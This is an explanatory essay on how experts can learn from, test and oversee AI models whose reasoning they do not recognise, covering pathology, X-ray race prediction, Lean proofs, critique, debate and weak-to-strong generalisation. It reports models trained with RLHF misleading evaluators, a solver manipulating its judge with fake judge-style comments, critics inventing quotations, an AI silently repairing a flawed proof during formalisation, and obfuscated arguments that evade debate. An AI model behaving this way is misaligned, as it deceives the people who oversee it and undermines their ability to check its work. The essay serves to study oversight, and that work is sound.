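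The study is limited evidence about specialists, since its participants were lay people learning a strategy that humans already understand. It also didn't test the kind of conversation that Kim and colleagues have in mind, because everyone in a group read the same text, regardless of what they had misunderstood. The models that wrote the explanations, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now. But models' ratings of the explanations did not predict what people learned in this study, and that is a problem for newer tutors too. Testing explanations on grandmasters or pathologists is expensive, so developers will be tempted to rely on such ratings instead.

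### From using a concept to correcting it

The grandmasters passed the test by choosing AlphaZero's move. A player who had found an even better move would have failed, and so would one who correctly saw that the concept did not apply. This scoring suits a chess lesson, but it can't show whether a player can correct the program. To test that, researchers could mix in positions where a weaker version of AlphaZero applies the concept and chooses a bad move. A player who had learned enough to correct the program would reject those moves more often than good ones.

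After a short course, the pathologists could find the tumour adipose feature, and they could have overruled a network that reported it where there was only nerve tissue. But they could not say why it predicted death. Wulczyn and colleagues checked that it was not just a sign of how deep the tumour had grown, but they left open whether it reflects obesity, inflammatory bowel disease, the shape of the tumour's border or an effect of fat cells on the cancer. These explanations would call for different corrections. If the feature only reflected obesity, for example, it might be little help in judging how aggressive a thin patient's tumour is. A pathologist who has only learned to recognise the feature has no basis for telling the network to ignore it in such patients.

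Learning from the model can make an expert's corrections worse. In the earlier example, the expert rejected 60% of the shortcuts and 20% of the discoveries, so a rejection tripled the odds that a feature was a shortcut. Suppose she studies the model's own examples until most of its features look familiar, and then rejects only 10% of either kind. Her rejections would no longer help distinguish shortcuts from discoveries. If the lessons instead led her to reject only 5% of the discoveries but still 60% of the shortcuts, a rejection would multiply the odds by 12. Teaching helps only if it mainly changes her mind about the discoveries, and examples chosen by the model can't ensure that, because the model relies on both kinds.

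Learning from a model also takes time. The four grandmasters studied three or four concepts each. Wulczyn and colleagues published the tumour adipose feature in 2021, and L'Imperio and colleagues published their validation in 2023. The evidence is still incomplete even for the sign that pathologists found on their own, since the meta-analysis *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* includes only retrospective studies. Developers replace language models in much less time than this research takes. Kim and colleagues warn that human understanding could fall behind without major breakthroughs.

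An expert doesn't have to learn everything the model knows, though. In Wulczyn and colleagues' data, the amount of the tumour adipose feature on a patient's slides predicted five-year survival nearly as well as the whole network did, with 81% of the network's advantage over guessing in one set of patients and 98% in the other. A few well-chosen concepts may therefore cover much of what a specialised model contributes. They may also remain useful when a new model arrives, because tumours grow next to fat regardless of which network reads the slides. What a pathologist has learned about one network's tendencies, such as making more errors on blurred images, may not apply to the next one.

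## How can a reason be tested when no expert recognises it?

An expert who doesn't recognise a feature can still test it. She can try the model on patients from another hospital, alter the image, or run an experiment whose result would depend on whether the feature is a shortcut or a discovery. She can do all of this without an opinion about the feature, as long as she has some idea of what else it could be.

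### Race in X-rays

Radiologists widely believe that identifying a patient's race from a medical image is almost impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image networks to do it. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category rather than a biological one. The chest X-rays came from three collections with more than 200,000 images each.

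Each network's score is the probability that it ranks a random member of a racial group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. The main network scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new images from the collection it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Networks for other kinds of image scored 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the source of the information. They tested how well other facts about the patients predicted race, and how well networks could predict it from altered X-rays.

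| What the model received | Score for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.57 and 0.61 (two collections) |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 |
| Average brightness of tissue | 0.50 |
| X-ray with the brightest parts, such as bone, clipped | 0.94 and 0.96 (two collections, Black patients) |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
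| Blurred X-ray | 0.64 to 0.72 |

These scores rule out less than they seem to. Body-mass index reduces a person's build to one number, but an X-ray shows much more of it. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other features could account for part of the result. They also list a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, which scored only 0.75, but they don't discuss the drop. A smaller training set might explain it, but disease may also matter more than the scores for diagnoses alone suggest.

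They also trained networks on images that kept only the broad shapes or only the fine texture. The networks could still identify race from either kind, and they performed well even on texture-only images that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays. Scores stayed above 0.95 for images of at least 160 by 160 pixels and were better than chance even at 4 by 4. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as useful as the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that attribution maps highlighted, the score fell but never below 0.67. They could not trace the information to any part of the body, any level of detail or any known physical difference.

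Later work suggests an ordinary explanation for part of this. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The networks seemed to be predicting known traits that differ between racial groups in a particular set of patients. For example, if a hospital's Black patients are older than its White patients, a network that detects age will often get race right there and do worse elsewhere.

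The chest X-ray networks did transfer, so local differences of this kind can't fully explain their performance. Images aren't the only source of this information either. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

### Other hospitals and other machines

Testing a model at another site is a good way to expose shortcuts that exist at only one site. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 and pneumonia models that had learned which institution an image came from.

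The X-ray networks passed this test, so they probably didn't depend on one hospital's habits. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single machine could also predict race, and differences between hospitals or machines could not have helped them.

A pass is weaker evidence when the hospitals share habits. Many hospitals use a portable machine to X-ray patients who are too ill to stand. A network that recognised the portable machine's images could appear to detect severe illness at all of these hospitals. A failure is also hard to interpret, because another machine may not record a genuine sign clearly.

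Even an imperfect test can be worth running. Suppose a genuine sign passes 90% of the time and a shortcut passes 20% of the time. A feature with a 50% chance of being genuine before the test has an 82% chance after passing, which is above the 75% needed to justify keeping it in the earlier hospital example. But testing at a second hospital with the same portable machines would add little evidence, because a shortcut that passed at the first would probably pass again.

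### Taking the suspected feature away

An expert who suspects that a trained network relies on a particular feature can check by removing that feature from the images and giving the network the altered versions. She can also train a new network on the altered images, but that shows only whether the remaining information is enough to get the same answers.

Many of Gichoya and colleagues' experiments were of the second kind. They show that if someone tried to correct a network by masking parts of the image, it could learn to predict race from whatever was left. They don't show which clues the original networks used.

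A removal test can also mislead when clues are redundant. Suppose each square of a three-by-three grid contains the same clue, and any one square is enough to produce the model's score. If the expert removes any single square, the score stays the same, and she might wrongly conclude that none of the squares matters. She would have to remove all nine to see an effect. The X-ray networks behaved much like this, since no single square of such a grid was essential.

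A drop in accuracy isn't conclusive either, because the alteration itself may have disrupted the network's predictions. Painting over the gel in the sugar beet images may have had this effect.

### Pairs of images that differ in one respect

Software can suggest features to test by generating a counterfactual image, a copy with a small, realistic edit that changes the model's answer. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses this definition for retinal photographs and scans. The expert compares the original with the copy and describes the difference.

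For example, if the answer changes when the red sports car is turned blue, colour matters. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) proposed such altered images for medical use because the relevant information in medical images often lies in texture and structure.

*Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes software that adds signs of disease to brain scans, or removes them, to raise or lower a classifier's confidence. The patterns it added and removed closely matched those already known, which is a useful check on the method but doesn't show how well it would work with a pattern that nobody knows.

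*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* describes how Lang and colleagues (2024) used generated images to look for unknown patterns in medical data. They trained a classifier on photographs of the retina or the outside of the eye, or on chest X-rays. They then trained an image generator called StylEx, and software picked out the visual attributes that most affected the classifier's predictions. People examined these attributes and proposed explanations for them. The attributes were associated with demographic traits and with diseases, but the method can't establish what causes the associations. It also needs experts from several disciplines, because a visible difference may have a social cause that a doctor would not think of.

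The sugar beet biologist could compare two pictures of a disc that differ only in reflectance at 900 nanometres, with the invisible light shown in a false colour. She might not recognise the feature, but she may know that a leaf's infrared reflectance depends partly on its water content and remember that the infected plants had spent two days in humid bags. Comparing the pictures would then give her something specific to test.

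The pair of images is useful only if the generator changes what the model uses and little else. A generator trained on real images may change several things at once, because they usually occur together. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* describes a system that shows how a patient's X-ray would look with a different age, sex or diagnosis, rather than what a model uses. It relies on its designers' assumptions about cause and effect, and a second model checks whether the result is clinically plausible. That is sensible for teaching students, but the check could discard the feature that no expert recognises.

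### Changing the plant instead of the picture

The biologist can now test whether the network detects the fungus or a lingering effect of the bags. She sprays new healthy plants with spore-free water, keeps them in the same bags for the same 48 hours, and cuts 60 discs from them. In this invented example, the network classifies 90% of infected discs and 5% of untreated discs as diseased.

If the feature reflects the humidity, the network should classify about 54 of the 60 new discs as diseased. If it reflects the fungus, the number should be about 3. A result of 4 would practically rule out humidity as the explanation, and a result of 50 would show that the feature is a shortcut. If the result is 25, the network probably uses both.

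The biologist can run this experiment without seeing or understanding the feature. She does need to know how the two groups of plants differed apart from the fungus, which she learns from the greenhouse rather than from the images. Each comparison rules out only the explanation it was designed to test. She can guard against differences she hasn't thought of, such as a sunnier bench, by assigning plants to treatments at random. But random assignment won't help with something that always accompanies the treatment, as the bags may have done in the original study.

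Even a clear result doesn't settle what she has discovered. The feature might be a general reaction to infection, and the network would then also misdiagnose leaves with another disease as having this fungus. She would need to test plants with that other disease to find out, and plants in a field to learn whether the feature is useful there.

Doctors can't infect patients to test a feature, so they often have to wait for outcomes, such as survival in the case of the tumour adipose feature. A randomised trial could show whether patients do better when doctors use a model, but not which of its features caused the improvement.

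### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can check a reason that no expert recognises. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, checks that each step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. The same rules apply to odd-looking steps and familiar ones, so the check doesn't depend on anyone's intuition.

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean certificate for every argument. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it published 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores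 y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of their main results had a Lean version. OpenAI had warned that some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit had found the problem, whereas Infobae credits outside experts.

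Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

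A faithful translation into Lean would have exposed the sign error, but an AI system may repair a mistake while translating. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 for all *x* ≥ −1.

The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, but the expression equals 1. Astra replaced it with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily have believed the original argument was sound.

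Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In one place, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs five, so Lean has verified a weaker claim than the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the paper's, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

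The mismatch does little harm to someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true. But it matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its steps, because the paper's explanation may not describe the reasoning that Lean checked.

People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If a definition describes objects that don't exist, Lean will accept any claim about "all" of them. A statement without this error may still fall short of the problem people wanted to solve. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The physicists who assessed the proof later released the Lean code.

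Peter Woit of Columbia University, a fierce critic of the announcement, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the assessment mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the written claims. Lean can't settle his objection, because he disputes whether this was the right statement to prove.

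A verified proof can also leave experts without a reason they understand. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself. The number theorist Dongryul Kim has found OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture useful in his own work, although nobody had verified it by late November. He doubts that anyone understands it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

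Mathematicians can at least state exactly what they want to prove, but the biologist has no formal definition of a diseased leaf that software could use to derive the right diagnosis. She has to rely on experiments that make one explanation more likely than another.

### Valid features that people may not want to use

A feature can pass every test and still be one that a doctor or a court should not use. Suppose a court's model predicts which defendants will return for trial, and it relies on an unfamiliar feature that works in every district. Researchers then find that the feature reflects whether the defendant owns a car. A judge may decide that nobody should stay in jail for lack of a car, even if the model becomes less accurate without that information. She can decide this without being better than the model at predicting who will return, but only once she knows what the feature stands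 for.

The same trait can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Doctors use age-dependent reference values to interpret heart ultrasounds, and few patients would object. Race is more contentious, partly because earlier studies found that automated X-ray diagnosis worked less well for some groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* is about models that classify sick patients as healthy, which leaves those patients untreated. Gichoya and colleagues note that such models would make this mistake more often with Black patients and with women.

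They go further and write that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race to produce different outcomes. Their experiments don't establish this. They trained networks to predict race, which shows that the images contain this information, but a network trained to detect pneumonia may not use it.

Researchers don't need to see race in an X-ray to investigate this. If the data include each patient's self-reported race, they can measure how closely an unfamiliar feature correlates with race and whether the model makes more errors for one racial group. Gichoya and colleagues recommend recording race for this purpose and auditing models by race, sex and age.

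An expert who decides that race must not count can't strike out a feature that is spread over the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a medical imaging model "colorblind" by removing the relevant features, and recommend designing models to produce equal outcomes instead. The expert could require, for example, that the model miss disease equally often in every group. Her correction would apply to the model's results, which the hospital could check without locating the feature.

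## Can AI-written arguments help people judge answers beyond their own ability?

The biologist can rerun her greenhouse experiment with humid bags, but people who supervise an AI system rarely have time to run an experiment on every answer. More often they read the answer and the model's argument for it, then accept or reject the answer. The argument helps them only if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

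### Explanations that people can check

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as the people themselves. With this advice, people did better than either they or the system did alone. Explaining the advice didn't improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

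Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help when they make an answer easy to verify. Their example is a program that claims a maze has a way through and draws the path. In an invented case where every maze has a way through, the program draws a valid path 70% of the time, and a person working alone finds one 80% of the time. She can tell at a glance whether a drawn path is valid, so she accepts the valid ones and tries the other 30% of the mazes herself. If those are no harder for her than the rest, the pair succeeds on 70 + 0.8 × 30 = 94% of the mazes, even though the program alone does worse than she does. However, a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

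Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of check. In the five where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three, the combination outperformed either alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five results where a check was possible, and Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed one after the results were public.

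They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for this purpose, because a valid path is valid however the program found it. But their argument covers only single decisions. A valid path through one maze doesn't show how the program will handle the next, and the biologist wants to know how her network will behave on leaves she hasn't seen. They also think that for most tasks, no explanation makes the answer easy to verify. An attribution map may show a doctor what influenced a diagnosis, but she can't use it to check whether the diagnosis is correct.

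### Arguments that win approval

When people can't check an argument, they may judge it by how convincing it is, and a model can learn to exploit this during training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve of. It concludes that this imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

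For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only for answering questions correctly or for writing programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". This reward had fewer side effects, but it didn't train the model to write arguments that would help people recognise the right answers.

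Current models are also more persuasive than elite human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, and rated it again. The debaters moved ratings by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them helped the debaters narrow the gap but not close it.

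The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers restricted an AI system to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

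Policy opinions can't be scored as correct or incorrect, so the study doesn't show how often AI would persuade people of a wrong answer. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. But a supervisor's verdict usually takes effect long before then, so this decline offers little reassurance about supervision. If an expert approves an explanation because it contains many claims, and training rewards the model for her approval, its next explanation will probably contain even more claims.

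### Critique

A second model can look for flaws in an answer instead of defending it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a contract thousands of pages long. One model writes the contract, another searches it for flaws and quotes the lines that contain them, and a lawyer reads those lines and decides whether the objection is sound. The method assumes that a flaw is easier to recognise than to find, and that the critic can find the flaws that matter. If the critic finds nothing, the lawyer learns less, because the critic may have missed a flaw.

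Early results were encouraging. Shah and colleagues report that AI-written critiques helped people find problems in summaries (Saunders and others, 2022) and bugs in code (McAleese and others, 2024). But AI critics can also invent problems. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will improve fast enough to find the flaws in stronger models' work.

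*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when critique helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's solutions. The judges were AI models rather than people. The stronger model solved 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge decided whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, only the stronger model argued, in defense of its solution. In the other condition, a critic based on the same model also argued for or against the solution. The score is the average of the judge's F1 on correct solutions and its F1 on incorrect ones.

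| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and letting both sides reply made no measurable difference.

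Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good at recognizing correct solutions, and the judges checked solutions much less often once a critic had commented. This resembles the over-reliance that Bansal and colleagues found in people. With only five pairings, the study can't separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of the models' general ability, but both conditions can be tested before anyone relies on a critic.

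### Debate

A judge who can't tell whether a criticism is sound can ask for a reply to it, and then for a reply to the reply. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model try to convince a judge of opposite answers, attacking each other's claims for a few rounds.

A simplified example shows how this could help a weak judge. Suppose an answer is right only if ten claims are true, each of those depends on ten others, and each of these on ten more. The judge could check any one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom, but not all of them. If the answer is wrong, at least one of the first ten claims must be false. The honest debater picks that one, then a false claim beneath it, and finally a false claim at the bottom. The judge checks only that last claim and correctly rejects the answer.

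Debate works only if the honest debater can find the false claim at every level of the argument and the judge recognises it at the bottom. More generally, debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. A dishonest debater could try to do so by affirming a claim in one line of argument and denying it in another. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent erases the debater's memory of the discussion, asks whether the claim is true, and brings the answer back into the debate. If it contradicts what the debater said there, that counts against the debater.

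Experiments before 2025 had mixed results, according to a review by Shah and colleagues. Many used a reading test in which the debaters had the text and the judge saw only verified quotations. Two studies from 2022 found no significant gain in the judge's accuracy. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, training models to win debates raised judges' accuracy by about 4%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that, on the tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not significantly better than having the weak judge answer alone.

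The most relevant recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The 507 judges were not experts in the topics, which were little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The judges chose between two specific statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

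Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Among people who questioned a single adviser, who argued for either the right or the wrong statement, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not significant. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. Random guessing would give 53 or more right answers about 9% of the time. So debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it isn't clear that the readers ended up more accurate than chance. Their 9-point lead over the people with an adviser could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

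People who were more confident after reading a debate were more often right. In a pooled sample, 61% of readers were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. This gives some support to weighting an expert's corrections by her certainty. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in groups brought no further improvement.

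AI judges started with much more knowledge of the topics, and debate did not reliably help them:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

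The drop for Gemma, the smallest model in the table, suggests that arguments can hurt judges that can't follow them at all. Style can mislead people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), changing how one side presented its case shifted the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it was right.

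### Training against a critic

Carro and colleagues used an existing model as the debater and did not train it to win over the judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes for its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

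Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, for example, about 90% of its solutions included comments written to look like the judge's own. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training.

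The critics were less honest than this result might suggest. One version of their instructions told them to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded them for defeating the solver, and by the end they rarely did so. In early trials without a word limit, their critiques grew longer until the critics won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer. Shorter messages had similarly removed the AI systems' advantage over human debaters. But a short limit also makes a subtle error harder to explain.

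When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy with this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the stronger one. In another test, the researchers used the right answers to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic improved slowly, although separate training showed it could learn to classify solutions accurately. So a critic that can tell whether an answer is right may still fail to convince the judge.

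It is also uncertain whether debate will keep working as the difference in ability grows. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and others (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but that success became less likely in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Decomposition

A person can have a hard question split into easier ones instead of judging a dispute about it. In iterated amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, AI helpers answer the easier questions and a person combines their answers. The combined answers become training data for better helpers, which can then take on harder questions. Recursive reward modelling is similar, but people train the helpers by giving feedback on the simpler problems.

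The method assumes that such parts exist, that someone can find them, and that checking them is enough to verify the whole. If the person has a 99% chance of judging each part correctly and her errors are independent, she judges all 100 parts correctly only 37% of the time. If the chance is 99.9%, she does so 90% of the time. Debate would let her skip most of this checking, but only if an opponent can point to the faulty part.

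Sometimes no opponent can find the flaw in a false argument. In an obfuscated argument, a false conclusion rests on many plausible steps, and even the model that wrote them can't identify which one is wrong. If one step in 1,000 is false and the honest debater has to guess, it has a 0.1% chance of picking that step. The judge then sees an argument that looks sound wherever she checks it. Shah and colleagues regard this as an open problem for debate.

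They describe experiments on critique and debate, but only proposals for decomposition. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) comes closer to testing decomposition. In its protocol, two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with a consensus. Compared with debate, this raised performance by 6.3% for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. The comparison used one pair of models. A consensus may be easier to follow, but if both models make the same mistake, the judge gets no warning.

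### Training only on what people can judge

Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and others introduced in 2023, uses human feedback only on cases people can judge, and it doesn't use arguments. Researchers try to set up training so that a stronger model learns what people intended and applies it to harder cases. To test this, they replace the people with a weak model and train a stronger model on its imperfect labels.

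The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*student* − *supervisor*) / (*ceiling* − *supervisor*).

Here *supervisor* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. With invented values of 60%, 75% and 90%, the student recovers half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. Kenton and colleagues' figure of 45% has the same form, but its lower reference point is a model trained without a critic, so the two kinds of figure aren't comparable.

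People need the method for questions that have no correct labels, and nobody can calculate the ceiling for those questions. A good average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the biologist labels leaf discs by eye and trains a network only on healthy discs and discs with obvious spots. The network might learn to recognise the disease, or it might learn to predict what she would call diseased. Both versions would give the same answers on every training disc, so she can't tell from her labels which one she has. On infected discs without spots, the first would give the right answer and the second would repeat her mistake.

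In 2025, Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about debate, because nobody understood generalisation well enough to guarantee that a model would follow people's intent in harder cases. Attempts to read the right answer from a model's internal activity had a similar problem. One method looked for an internal signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Later work showed that arbitrary features could meet this condition, and that the method tended to find the most prominent feature in the data. Methods that learn from correct human labels did better, but it was unclear whether they would work on questions too hard for people to label.

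### When there is no argument to check

Critique, debate and decomposition all rely on a model stating its reasons in a form that someone can examine. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible for "inferences without succinct justification". For example, a model may reach a correct conclusion from statistical patterns in a large dataset, or from a concept, learned through experience, that has no short description. Shah and colleagues write that oversight should take such reasons into account even when nobody can make them explicit, but they name no method that does so.

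Some conclusions only seem to be beyond people's ability to judge. Nobody at the board could briefly justify AlphaGo's 37th move, but the full justification consists of moves and replies. An opponent could propose a reply, the program could answer it, and a judge could follow that one line of play. Debate suits long arguments like this, made of steps that people can recognise.

A statistical judgement may have no such steps. Suppose 1,000 independent signs in a leaf each multiply the odds of infection by 1.01, and none points the other way. Together they multiply the odds by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so the diagnosis is almost certain. Each sign might occur in 50.5% of infected leaves and 50% of healthy ones. Detecting that difference for a single sign would take about 157,000 leaves of each kind, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A critic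 can't point to a decisive flaw, a debate that follows one line of argument reaches a sign that hardly matters on its own, and decomposition produces 1,000 parts that the biologist can't check.

This also puts an honest debater at a disadvantage. It can only report that the leaf resembles many infected ones, while its opponent can invent a clear botanical reason for the wrong answer. Training would then favour debaters that offer such reasons, including those that defend the right answer with a reason unrelated to how they reached it.

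One response is imitative generalisation, which aims to make a model generalise from data as a person would. This could help with patterns that people would accept if they had time to study all the data. It doesn't obviously help with the 1,000 signs, because the biologist has no view about whether any of them should count.

Weak-to-strong generalisation avoids the objection because it doesn't rely on arguments. But it leaves the biologist unable to tell whether the network learned to recognise the disease or to copy her labelling habits. People could also refuse to act on any conclusion that a model can't justify. That would protect them from hidden shortcuts, but they would lose every discovery of this kind too.

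A more promising reply is to argue about the model's record instead of its reasons. The biologist can't check the 1,000 signs one by one, but she can check the network's diagnoses of a few dozen leaves whose condition she knows. One debater could cite the network's success on those leaves, and the other could look for a reason it might not carry over to other leaves, such as that all the infected plants had spent two days in plastic bags. The biologist can understand that objection without understanding the signs, and she can test it in the greenhouse.

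Here the critic supplies the rival explanation that she might not have thought of, and finding one is often the hardest part of designing a test. None of the experiments above measured whether the arguments led judges to a useful experiment, only whether judges reached the right verdict after reading them. The approach also needs outcomes that arrive in time. If a model recommends a policy whose effects take thirty years to appear, the debaters can discuss the model's record on other questions, but they have to argue about whether that record applies.
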